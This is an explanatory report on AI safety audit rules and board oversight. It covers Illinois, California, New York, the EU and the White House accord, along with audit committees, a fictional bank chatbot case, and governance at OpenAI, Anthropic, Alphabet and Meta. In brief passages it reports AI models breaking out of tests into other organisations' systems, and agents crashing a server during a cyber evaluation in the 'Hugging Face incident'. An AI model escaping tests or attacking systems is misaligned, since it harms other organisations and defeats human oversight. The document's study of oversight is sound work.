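Much of the Illinois Act follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both laws rely on disclosure (DLA Piper, 2026; Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). Large developers publish frameworks and reports on their models, and they tell the state about serious incidents. Neither law requires a yearly outside audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that did, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

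Disclosure laws still give outsiders something to check. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53 only because OpenAI had published its framework. But the group had no right to see the company's internal records, a right that an auditor in Illinois should have.

Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine considers them "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are fair, since the disclosure duties are similar but only Illinois requires an audit. The patchwork may matter less in practice, because a developer that publishes its Illinois audit online gives the same information to readers in every state.

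### When Europe requires an outside assessment

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to complete a conformity assessment before they sell them. This is a check that the system meets the Act's rules on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Who does the check depends on the type of system:

- For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts, the provider follows the existing procedure for that product. This often involves a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products.
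- For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the provider may assess itself if it has fully applied the official European standards. Otherwise, it needs a notified body.
- For the other listed uses, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider assesses itself.

Under the third rule, which covers many systems, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants can assess its own product in Paris, but an employer that uses the same software in New York City may need an independent bias audit. A crisis chatbot would probably not be high-risk unless it counted as a medical device.

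Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable ones have had to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The Act does not require an outsider to do the evaluation. But companies that sign the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these rules, agree to have independent external evaluators test their models in addition to doing their own testing.

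The requirement to use outside evaluators has two main exceptions. It does not apply if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help new ones get started.

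Evaluators under the Code measure what a model can do, while Illinois auditors will check whether a company followed its own rules and need not test its models. A company that operates in both the EU and Illinois will have to arrange both kinds of work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused. Companies that do not sign can show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

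### Two proposals for audits

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would license private organisations to verify leading developers. This would give the federal government a say in who may audit, a choice Illinois leaves to the developer. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and may then find more support. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes the November elections as a "blue tidal wave" for the Democrats and predicts that Congress will scrutinise AI companies more closely.

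A federal law could also replace the Illinois audit. The Illinois Act lets a developer follow a federal rule instead if the rule has equivalent or stricter requirements for audits and incident reports. This would prevent duplicate work without letting a weaker federal rule replace the state one.

The other proposal is a California ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, put forward in January 2026. It included independent audits of child safety. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. An early version of the bill also required regular third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement. The school could learn from a child-safety audit whether the chatbot helps pupils in crisis, which the Illinois audits are not designed to assess.

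### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Several of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers:

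1. Controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

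This structure is sensible and similar to the one large companies use for their finances. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) points out that it has no penalties.

The accord also does not stop a company from hiring an auditor that helped design the controls, which Desai gives as an example of an auditor whose objectivity would deserve scrutiny. In another of her examples, an auditor finds a serious security flaw, and the developer disputes the finding and tries to narrow the audit's scope. Of the four layers, only the board committee would settle that dispute, and its members also work for the company.

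The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Bring in an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
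| Say which technical safety controls it will introduce, and when | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check that the company is keeping its promises | End of January 2027 |

The last commitment is the weakest. Each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by the January deadline, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so a company that missed the deadline could still claim to have kept the commitment.

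None of the deadlines requires an auditor to finish any work. Companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start without settled criteria. The board committee could also meet before the auditor has found anything, and its review of compliance would then depend mostly on what managers told it. The December dates are still useful because an auditor who arrives early can point out that a planned control would be impossible to check, while the company can still change it easily.

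Some companies may already have kept the promise to hire an auditor. Anthropic works with Accenture, and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Without a definition of "auditor", nobody can say whether these arrangements fulfill the promise.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Duty | Criteria | Auditor | Publication | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Yearly audit from 2028 | The Act's section on frameworks, including the developer's own framework | An outside firm that the developer chooses and pays | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
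| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure, with no yearly audit | The developer's framework and the state's reporting rules | None required | Frameworks and reports on models | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Assessment before sale | The Act's technical and organisational rules | A notified body for some systems, the provider for many others | No general duty to publish the full assessment | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
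| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation of the most capable models, with exceptions | Systemic risks | Independent evaluators whom the developer appoints | Summaries where necessary | None for refusing to sign; fines for breaking the AI Act |
| White House accord | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | The company's internal controls | An external auditor or evaluator, with no required qualifications | None promised | None |

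### Should audits be compulsory?

Voluntary commitments can take effect faster than laws, which is a good argument for them. The six companies promised in September to bring in auditors and set a deadline in December, while Illinois's audits cannot start until 2028. Auditors are also still working out their methods, and a law that fixed the wrong tests in 2026 could be hard to change. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026), and Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called it only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

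Voluntary access can also be deeper than the law requires. Anthropic gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI let investigators return for a third visit after the Hugging Face incident, though no American law required either. A company that has to admit an auditor may hand over only what its lawyers consider necessary.

A voluntary system is weak because the company with the most to hide has the most reason to stay out or leave. The accord covers only the companies that signed it, and a signatory could drop its auditor next year without paying a fine. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* reports that Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill, argued for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Waiting to see which companies break their promises would be a poor way to choose whom to regulate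 when the potential harm is that severe.

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making one, and to check that it is consistent with what they tell regulators and with their duties under state law. A company that advertised an audit it never completed could face a claim that it misled customers.

Compulsory audits can also backfire by giving developers a reason to promise less, since Illinois can penalise them for breaking their own frameworks. A developer could replace "we will halt training" with "we will consider appropriate measures", leaving the auditor almost nothing to test. Having to publish and justify important changes makes this more embarrassing but does not prevent it. A few minimum requirements in the law, such as testing every model for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely, would limit how far developers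 could weaken their frameworks.

On balance, the case for compulsory audits is stronger for the basic duties, which are to hold an audit every year, give the auditor access to the evidence, and publish the result. Companies and auditors can experiment with the rest. The accord's auditors will have about a year before the Illinois duty begins, which is long enough to learn which records they need and which tests work. Legislators will benefit only if the companies let the auditors publish what they learn.

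## What does an audit committee do in a company?

The six companies in the White House accord said they would aim to have a committee of independent directors check that the companies keep their promises. Publicly traded companies already have a similar committee for their accounts, called the audit committee. Its members are a small group of directors who don't work for the company. They choose the outside auditor, oversee the internal auditors and hear from both without managers in the room.

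The committee exists because managers should not choose and supervise the people who check them. If the finance director, who prepares the accounts, also hired the auditor, set the fee and decided whether to renew the contract, an auditor who found a serious error would have to report it to the person who made it. Internal auditors are in an even weaker position because they are employees, and a manager may control their pay.

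### The American rules

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after Enron's collapse, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to keep companies off the stock exchanges unless their audit committees met certain standards. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* put this requirement into effect in 2003 as Rule 10A-3. A company that breaks the rule gets a chance to correct the problem before it loses its listing.

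The current text, in eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, has four main requirements:

- **Independent members.** Every member must be a director, must not be an affiliate of the company (an executive, for example), and may accept no consulting or advisory fee from it. A fee to the member's spouse counts, as does one to a law firm or bank where the member is a partner.
- **Control of the auditor.** The committee appoints, pays and oversees the accounting firm, and settles its disagreements with managers over financial reporting.
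- **Complaints.** The committee must set up a way to handle complaints about accounting and auditing, including a confidential and anonymous channel for employees.
- **Advisers and money.** The committee may hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay for them. The committee decides how much is appropriate.

The ban on fees addresses a problem at Enron, where Lord Wakeham, a British politician on the audit committee, was also paid $6,000 a month as a consultant. Newly listed companies need one independent committee member from the start, a majority within 90 days, and a fully independent committee within a year.

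Under their own rules, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq generally require an audit committee to have at least three members who can read financial statements, one of whom must have deeper financial experience. The New York Stock Exchange also requires an internal audit function and regular private meetings between the committee and the auditors.

The rule was not written with AI in mind. It gives the committee control over accounting firms that do audits and similar work, so managers could still hire, pay and dismiss a firm that red-teams the company's chatbot. An employee who thinks the chatbot is dangerous has no right under the rule to use the anonymous channel unless the worry also concerns the accounts. A board can close both gaps by giving the committee wider duties in its charter, the document that sets out its powers. Even without wider duties, the committee can hire an AI specialist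 at the company's expense if it thinks it needs one to do its job.

In the European Union, shareholders appoint the auditor. When a large listed company changes audit firms, its audit committee must normally offer them at least two candidates and explain which it prefers. The American Rule 10A-3 allows for foreign laws that let shareholders decide, but any recommendation the company makes to them must come from the committee, not from managers. EU companies must also change firms after ten years, although member states may allow longer. American companies can keep the same firm indefinitely, provided that the partner in charge changes every five years. The EU is less strict about independence, usually requiring only a majority of the committee to be independent.

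### The three lines

The Institute of Internal Auditors promotes a "three lines" model for dividing the work of controlling risk. At a bank with a customer chatbot, for example, the first line is the team that runs the chatbot. It is responsible for the chatbot's risks and has to fix whatever goes wrong. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who set limits, review new products and challenge the first line's decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two.

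The chatbot team reports to the chief executive through its managers. The chief risk officer usually reports to the chief executive too, but should also be able to go directly to the board. The head of internal audit reports to the chief executive on office matters such as expenses, and to the audit committee on everything that affects the findings. The committee therefore approves the audit plan and the budget, and makes the final decision on hiring or dismissing the head of internal audit. The external auditor is outside all three lines and reports to the committee.

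The three lines aren't independent checks if each relies on the one before it. If compliance staff read only the test results that the chatbot team gives them, and internal auditors then confirm that compliance staff read them, only the team that built the chatbot has tested it.

### A year on the committee

The audit committee's annual cycle starts in the autumn if the company's financial year ends in December. The head of internal audit ranks the company's activities by risk and proposes which to examine in the coming year with the staff available. The committee approves this plan and should ask what it leaves out. The external auditor also presents its own plan and fee.

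In the winter, the external auditor reports what it found in the accounts, and the committee decides whether to recommend the accounts to the full board. The committee then meets the external auditor and the head of internal audit separately, without managers. It can usefully ask them whether anyone refused them information and what they argued about with managers. The spring is a good time to judge the external auditor's work. In Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, a survey of nearly 250 committee members published in September 2026, 52% put the audit team's leadership, experience and continuity among their top three considerations.

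Internal auditors report findings throughout the year. For each one, managers say whether they accept it, what they will do, who is responsible and by what date. The auditors keep a list of overdue actions and retest the fix before they close the finding. Without this follow-up, the same finding can recur every year. PwC's *Your Q3 audit committee guide* (2026) recommends revisiting the audit plan in the third quarter, when the committee can see how the year's risks are developing.

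The committee's chair reports to the board after each meeting. Committees also review their own performance. One member told Tapestry Networks (2026) that their committee conducts its own review for a couple of years, then brings in an outsider for a more rigorous one.

### A bank's chatbot gets a fee wrong

Alder Bank and all its figures are invented. Withdrawals from other banks' cash machines were free until 1 March, when Alder began charging $5 for them. Its chatbot runs on a supplier's language model and looks up answers in a library of the bank's documents. Someone added the new price list to the library but left the old one there.

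Internal audit had planned a review of the chatbot for May. The auditors drew a random sample of 400 real conversations about fees from March and April, and two people compared each answer with the correct price list. The chatbot had given wrong information in 36 of them (9%). Allowing for sampling error, the true rate was probably between 6% and 12%. The bank had held about 50,000 such conversations in those two months, so the chatbot had misinformed roughly 3,000 to 6,000 customers. It had relied on the old price list in 28 of the 36 cases and had made up an exemption in the other eight.

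The auditors graded the finding "high", the second of the bank's four grades. The head of the chatbot team argued for "medium" because the sums were small. He was right about the sums. If 4,500 customers had each paid the fee ten times, the total would be $225,000, too little to matter in a large bank's accounts, and an external auditor looking for material errors could reasonably have ignored it. But the internal auditors' scale also covered harm to customers and breaches of the law, and the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had warned in 2023 that banks risk breaking the law when their chatbots give customers wrong information. The auditors also chose the higher grade because neither the chatbot team nor compliance had noticed the fault.

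The committee discussed the finding in June. In her private session, the head of internal audit described the disagreement over its grade, and the committee kept the grade at "high". Managers promised to delete the old price list within a week, refund customers who had received wrong information and paid the fee, and tell the regulator. The committee also asked for a target that the auditors could test, and they settled on an error rate below 1%, which meant 300 new conversations without an error.

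In July, the managers reported that they had fixed the problem. The auditors wrote 300 new questions, and the chatbot got five wrong because deleting the price list had not stopped it from inventing exemptions. The team then changed the design so that the chatbot copies every fee from the bank's price database instead of composing the figure itself. The auditors retested it in September, again with new questions, and found no errors. They closed the finding, and the committee's chair told the board why the first repair had failed.

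### What the committee should ask

The committee also asked why nobody had discovered a wrong price until an audit three months later. Its questions would be relevant to most companies that use AI.

| Subject | Question for managers | Answer at Alder Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which AI systems do we use, who is responsible for each, and what information does it depend on? | The bank's list included the chatbot but not its document library, so the pricing team did not know that a new fee affected it. |
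| Testing | Who wrote the tests, when did they last change, and what error rate is acceptable? | The team ran the same 50 questions every week. It had written them before launch, and none concerned the new fee. |
| Suppliers | What can the supplier change without telling us? | The supplier had replaced the model in April. The contract did not require any notice. |
| Incidents | How would a customer's complaint about the chatbot reach this committee? | 41 customers had complained by telephone. Staff recorded the calls as ordinary disputes about fees. |

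The PwC guide recommends similar subjects, including where a company uses AI and how it controls its higher-risk uses and important suppliers. Many boards could not yet get good answers. In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* by NACD, the American association of company directors, only 23% of 146 respondents reported an audit of where their company used AI. According to NACD, just 6% had set measures for managers to report.

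Grant Thornton, an audit firm, says the chairs of British audit committees are accountable for risks they do not manage, and are expected to probe without taking over the managers' job. The directors at Alder kept to this role when they asked for a target and a retest but did not write the test questions or choose the new design.

### Do independent, expert committees work better?

Researchers have mostly studied this question through restatements, in which a company admits that its published accounts were wrong and corrects them.

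In *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements*, Abbott, Parker and Peters (2004) compared 88 American companies that restated annual results between 1991 and 1999 with 88 similar companies that did not. Companies were less likely to restate if their audit committee was fully independent, met often or had a member with financial expertise.

Agrawal and Chadha (2005), in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, compared 159 restating companies with 159 matched ones, a larger sample. They found no link between restatements and the audit committee's independence. Restatements were less common when the board or audit committee had an independent director with financial expertise, a difference they describe as large. The two studies agree about expertise but not about independence.

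These studies do not show directly how much a financial expert would reduce an ordinary company's risk of a restatement, because researchers chose each sample so that half of the companies had restated, whereas only a small share of all companies do so in a normal year. The link may also not be causal, since a well-run company may both attract financial experts and keep accurate books. Restatements are an ambiguous measure, because a good committee may uncover an old error that a poor one would have left alone. All listed companies in the United States now need independent committees, so researchers can no longer easily compare them with companies that lack one.

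Enron is a useful warning here. Its audit committee's chairman was Robert Jaedicke, an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school.

Later work suggests that the type of expertise matters. Cohen, Hoitash and colleagues (2014) found that committee members who knew both accounting and the company's industry monitored financial reporting better than those who knew only accounting. None of these studies measured how well a committee oversees a chatbot, though it is reasonable to expect a similar pattern for AI.

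### Which committee oversees AI?

Most of the figures come from audit firms, which work with audit committees and could benefit if those committees took on more work. Deloitte ran its 2025 survey with the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms. EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) counts disclosures in large companies' annual filings. Henderson and Smith also wrote *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) for EY. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026) reports figures from Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote.

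| Source | Sample | Result | From an audit firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, 2025 | 237 respondents, mostly from boards of large American companies | The full board has the main responsibility at 58%, the audit committee at 20% (14% a year earlier) | Yes |
| EY, 2025 | 80 Fortune 100 companies | 40% assign AI to a committee (11% in 2024): 21% to audit, 25% to another, some to both | Yes |
| Society for Corporate Governance, 2026 | S&P 100 companies | 54% disclose some oversight of AI by the board, most often through an existing committee such as audit or technology | No |
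| Henderson and Smith, 2026 | S&P 500 companies | 17% have a technology committee (10% in 2018); most companies have widened an existing committee's duties, usually the audit committee's | Yes |

The numbers differ partly because Deloitte surveyed people about who had the main responsibility for AI, while the others counted public disclosures. A company may discuss AI at every board meeting without mentioning it in its filings. Together, the numbers suggest that the full board usually oversees AI itself and, when it delegates, most often chooses the audit committee.

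Audit committees that are responsible for overseeing AI may not be ready to do so. In Deloitte's 2026 survey, 82% of respondents called their oversight of AI "emerging or limited". The *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) by PwC, also an audit firm, found that 71% of directors thought their board needed stronger AI skills. Yet only 27% considered specialised expertise, such as in AI or cybersecurity, very important when choosing a new director, while 81% said the same of fitting in with the board's culture.

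### The audit committee or another one?

An audit committee already has much of what it needs to oversee AI. Its members are independent, it can pay for advisers, and it is used to asking for evidence and checking that managers have fixed problems. It also hears directly from internal audit, which is how Alder's directors learned about the chatbot.

An audit committee's main constraint is time. KPMG's *2025 Audit Committee Survey Insights* (2025) reports that most audit committees carry heavy risk agendas and that some are reconsidering what they should oversee. At 78% of the companies EY examined, they also oversee cybersecurity. Risk Management Magazine's *How Should Boards Govern AI and the Next Wave of Technology?* (2026) adds that a committee focused on risk may neglect the strategic side of AI, such as whether the company is adopting it too slowly. EY also found that other committees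 described their AI work more fully than audit committees did and more often had it written into their charters. This may reflect better disclosure more than better oversight, but a committee with a full agenda can easily drop a duty that isn't in its charter.

A technology committee can recruit people who understand the systems. However, Rule 10A-3 does not apply to it, so a member could earn consulting fees from the company. Directors who spend most of their time on what AI could do for the business may also find it harder to accept that a favourite project doesn't work. A risk committee is a more natural choice at a bank. In the Deloitte survey, as NACD reports, 48% of respondents from financial companies gave oversight of company-wide risk to a risk committee, compared with 8% of other respondents.

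Splitting the job between the risk and audit committees seems best for a large company. At Alder, the risk committee could decide whether the chatbot should discuss fees and what error rate the bank will tolerate, while the audit committee hears whether the chatbot meets that limit and whether managers have corrected the failures. That way, the people who set the limit would not be the only ones judging whether the bank had kept to it. Both committees' charters would have to state how the work is divided, and a director who sits on both could notice issues that neither covers. A smaller company without a risk committee would probably do better to give oversight of AI to its audit committee and pay for a good adviser than to set up a technology committee it cannot staff.

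## How do the boards of AI developers oversee safety?

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls the company that builds and sells ChatGPT. The company agreed to set up an Audit & Risk Committee of independent directors, like those at other large companies, which is supposed to oversee the accounts. The Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a model, belongs to the non-profit. An outside auditor who reported a dangerous model only to the Audit & Risk Committee would therefore be telling people whose main job is not model safety.

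### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI (2024) announced its safety committee, the members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, so the committee was not independent. Its job was to make recommendations to the full board. Later that year, OpenAI removed Altman from the committee and made Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, its chair. The other members were the chief executive of the website Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

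According to Fortune (2025), the committee's remit ranges from models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction to a chatbot so poorly designed that it harms people's mental health. A serious failure in crisis referrals could therefore fall within its remit.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes the following:

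- A contract gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend every meeting of its board and board committees. The chair also receives whatever information the board receives about AI safety.
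- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The non-profit must notify the Attorney General before it materially changes the committee's authority.

Delaware News (2025) lists similar conditions for Delaware. These powers are strong as written. The chair's right to attend meetings also connects the two committees, since Kolter could listen when auditors report to the Audit & Risk Committee.

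Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what counts as a "safety and security" issue. Without a public definition, managers who halved a model's testing time to meet a launch date could call it a commercial decision. The critics also found no public confirmation that the Audit & Risk Committee exists. They add that every director of the non-profit except Kolter was also a director of the company.

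In September 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher from outside the company, joined the non-profit's board and the safety committee. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. If he stays off the company's board, the committee will have two members who do not also have duties as directors of the company.

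### Has the committee ever delayed a model?

In May 2026, Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee's requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions. According to Not For Private Gain, he also testified that nobody had resisted.

This is good evidence that the committee's power is real. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, why, or for how long, so it can't tell whether the committee found a serious danger or just wanted a few more days for its review. Managers' lack of resistance could mean that they respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything expensive.

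The committee's part in the Hugging Face incident is even less clear. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. When the critics published their report in September, the public did not know whether anyone had told the committee about these events before the attack. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

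The prototype mainly responsible was never meant for release, so a committee that waited for managers to propose a launch could not have stopped it. The committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, but it can use that authority only if it hears about problems during development.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, gives some responsibility for overseeing safety to a group outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees also advise managers on major decisions. They receive advance notice of certain important board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate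 Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

The published terms don't let the Trust order Anthropic to hold back a model. If the trustees thought a release was too dangerous, they could advise against it or replace directors, and the new directors could then instruct the managers to stop it. Replacing directors would probably take too long to stop a launch planned for the following week.

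*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the board had seven seats shortly before the listing and that the Trust could fill four of them. The Trust had filled three, one of them with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Because one seat was vacant, the Trust had chosen only half of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

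Anthropic's founders also have a lot of power. According to the company's filing, a company that the founders organised has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. The Trust's governing agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check all of the Trust's powers or how those powers could be removed.

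*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees as of October: Stubbs, the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. They have impressive experience, but none is known mainly for research on AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body, "not an AI safety body". A fifth seat had been vacant since August, when a trustee left to become an Anthropic executive. There is no sign he did anything wrong, but a waiting period before trustees can join the company would prevent them from having to judge a company that might soon employ them.

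Anthropic needs an audit committee made up of independent directors in addition to the Trust. It is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from some requirements about independent directors but not from the audit committee requirement. Rule 10A-3 does not make the committee's directors responsible for the safety of Anthropic's models.

### Alphabet and Meta

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has an Audit and Compliance Committee, and Meta has an Audit & Risk Oversight Committee. Both committees oversee more than the accounts, but neither company created its committee to decide whether a model is safe to release. In 2024, Alphabet's shareholders rejected a proposal to add AI oversight to the committee's charter. Founders control most of the votes at both companies, so other shareholders cannot force such a change.

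Meta's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission over users' privacy required an independent privacy committee of the board and an outside assessor who reports to that committee every quarter. The same arrangement could work for an AI auditor, and Meta's directors already have experience with it.

| | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's Trust | Audit committees at Alphabet and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
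| Independence | No managers; most members have also been directors of the company | No managers or investors; trustees choose their successors | Independent directors, but founders control most shareholder votes |
| Expertise | Machine learning, AI alignment, security, law and business | Global health, national security, economics and physics | Members must understand accounts; they need not understand AI |
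| Information | Briefings from managers; the chair can attend the company's board meetings | Advance notice of some board actions | Reports from managers and auditors |
| Power to stop a release | Direct | Indirect, through the directors it elects | No special power; normally a matter for managers or the full board |
| Public reporting | No duty under the California agreement to list its decisions | No duty to make public filings | Charters and yearly statements to shareholders |

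OpenAI's committee has the clearest power over models. The Trust is further removed from managers, but it needs other people to act on its concerns. None of these bodies has to tell the public how often it objected to a release.

### The case for internal auditors

Directors who meet a few times a year cannot inspect a developer's test records themselves. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that each leading developer have a team that checks whether the company's risk management, controls and governance are adequate and work in practice. The team would be independent of senior managers and report directly to the board, usually through the audit committee.

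Schuett argues that developers need internal auditors because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, and because it is hard to prevent harm from a model once people are using it. In his view, developers also did not seem to follow the risk management practices that were normal in other industries. Internal auditors could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and hear from employees who are afraid to go to their managers.

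After the Hugging Face incident, for example, internal auditors could have asked who had the authority to stop the evaluation on 27 June, and whether that person saw the evidence. An outside auditor might take weeks to learn which team to ask, while internal auditors would already know the company and could come back every month.

Schuett also describes the limits of his proposal. Internal audit slows work down, which matters to a company racing its competitors. Senior managers can undermine the audit team's independence, for instance by influencing its budget or its members' careers. The value of internal audit also depends on whether the individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. An experienced bank auditor might confirm that a developer had completed all its safety tests but not notice that the tests were too easy.

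The internal safety teams promised under the White House accord may not fill this role, because the commitment that Stan lists does not specify whom they report to. A team that answers to the executive who decides on releases would not be an internal audit team in Schuett's sense.

OpenAI would also have to decide which board committee should receive the team's findings. A sensible rule would be to send findings about accounts and ordinary business risks to the company's Audit & Risk Committee, and findings about models to both that committee and the non-profit's safety committee. Otherwise, Kolter could miss a finding about models because he wasn't at the Audit & Risk Committee's meeting.

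### From an auditor's finding to a regulator

Homewood and colleagues propose compliance reviews to reassure people both inside and outside a company. They treat how the findings affect development and deployment as a separate design choice. If the reviewer checks each control in a framework, the directors can receive the result for each one, with the evidence for any failure, instead of a general statement that compliance was good.

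Suppose an outside auditor finds that the developer of Coder 4, an invented coding model, let its staff use the model for three weeks with a required safeguard switched off. The model is still in use. The finding could reach a regulator in five steps.

| Step | What should happen | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor to responsible executive | The executive receives the evidence and has a few days to correct factual errors. | The executive disputes how serious the failure is and keeps asking for more tests. |
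| Executive to safety committee | The committee receives the auditor's own report and meets the auditor without managers. | Managers send a summary that describes the failure as "an opportunity to improve monitoring", and the next meeting is two months away. |
| Committee to full board | The committee stops the use of the model, or asks the board to do so. | The committee can only advise, and the board treats the matter as commercial. |
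| Board to managers | Managers repair the safeguard by a fixed date, and the auditor retests it. | The board accepts a plan with no date, or nobody retests the repair. |
| Company to regulator | The company reports the failure and what it did about it. | The failure harmed nobody, so the company's lawyers decide it is not a reportable incident. |

Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar route for embedded evaluators, but a serious problem could go to a body such as OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's Trust instead of the board. A particularly serious problem would go to a government agency if that body or the board failed to deal with it. The developer would also have to publish which recommendations it intends to adopt, and then report its progress.

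A finding is probably easiest to lose at the second step, because managers can play it down without hiding anything. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full, unredacted report to the board as well as to executives, and in some cases to regulators. If the auditor sends it to all the directors and the executives on the same day, a misleading summary does much less damage.

At OpenAI, a finding about a safeguard would normally pass through several internal groups. According to OpenAI (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of employees assesses risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, while the board's committee oversees major releases. The advisory group could decide not to pass on a finding if its members thought the risk was acceptable.

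The last step depends heavily on the law. Illinois will receive a redacted copy of each compulsory audit, but not before 2028. California's agreement with OpenAI requires senior people from the company to be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter. It also provides for similar meetings with the non-profit's Mission & Strategy Committee, but not with its safety committee. The Attorney General's staff could ask for Kolter to attend.

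### Can part-time directors oversee a frontier developer?

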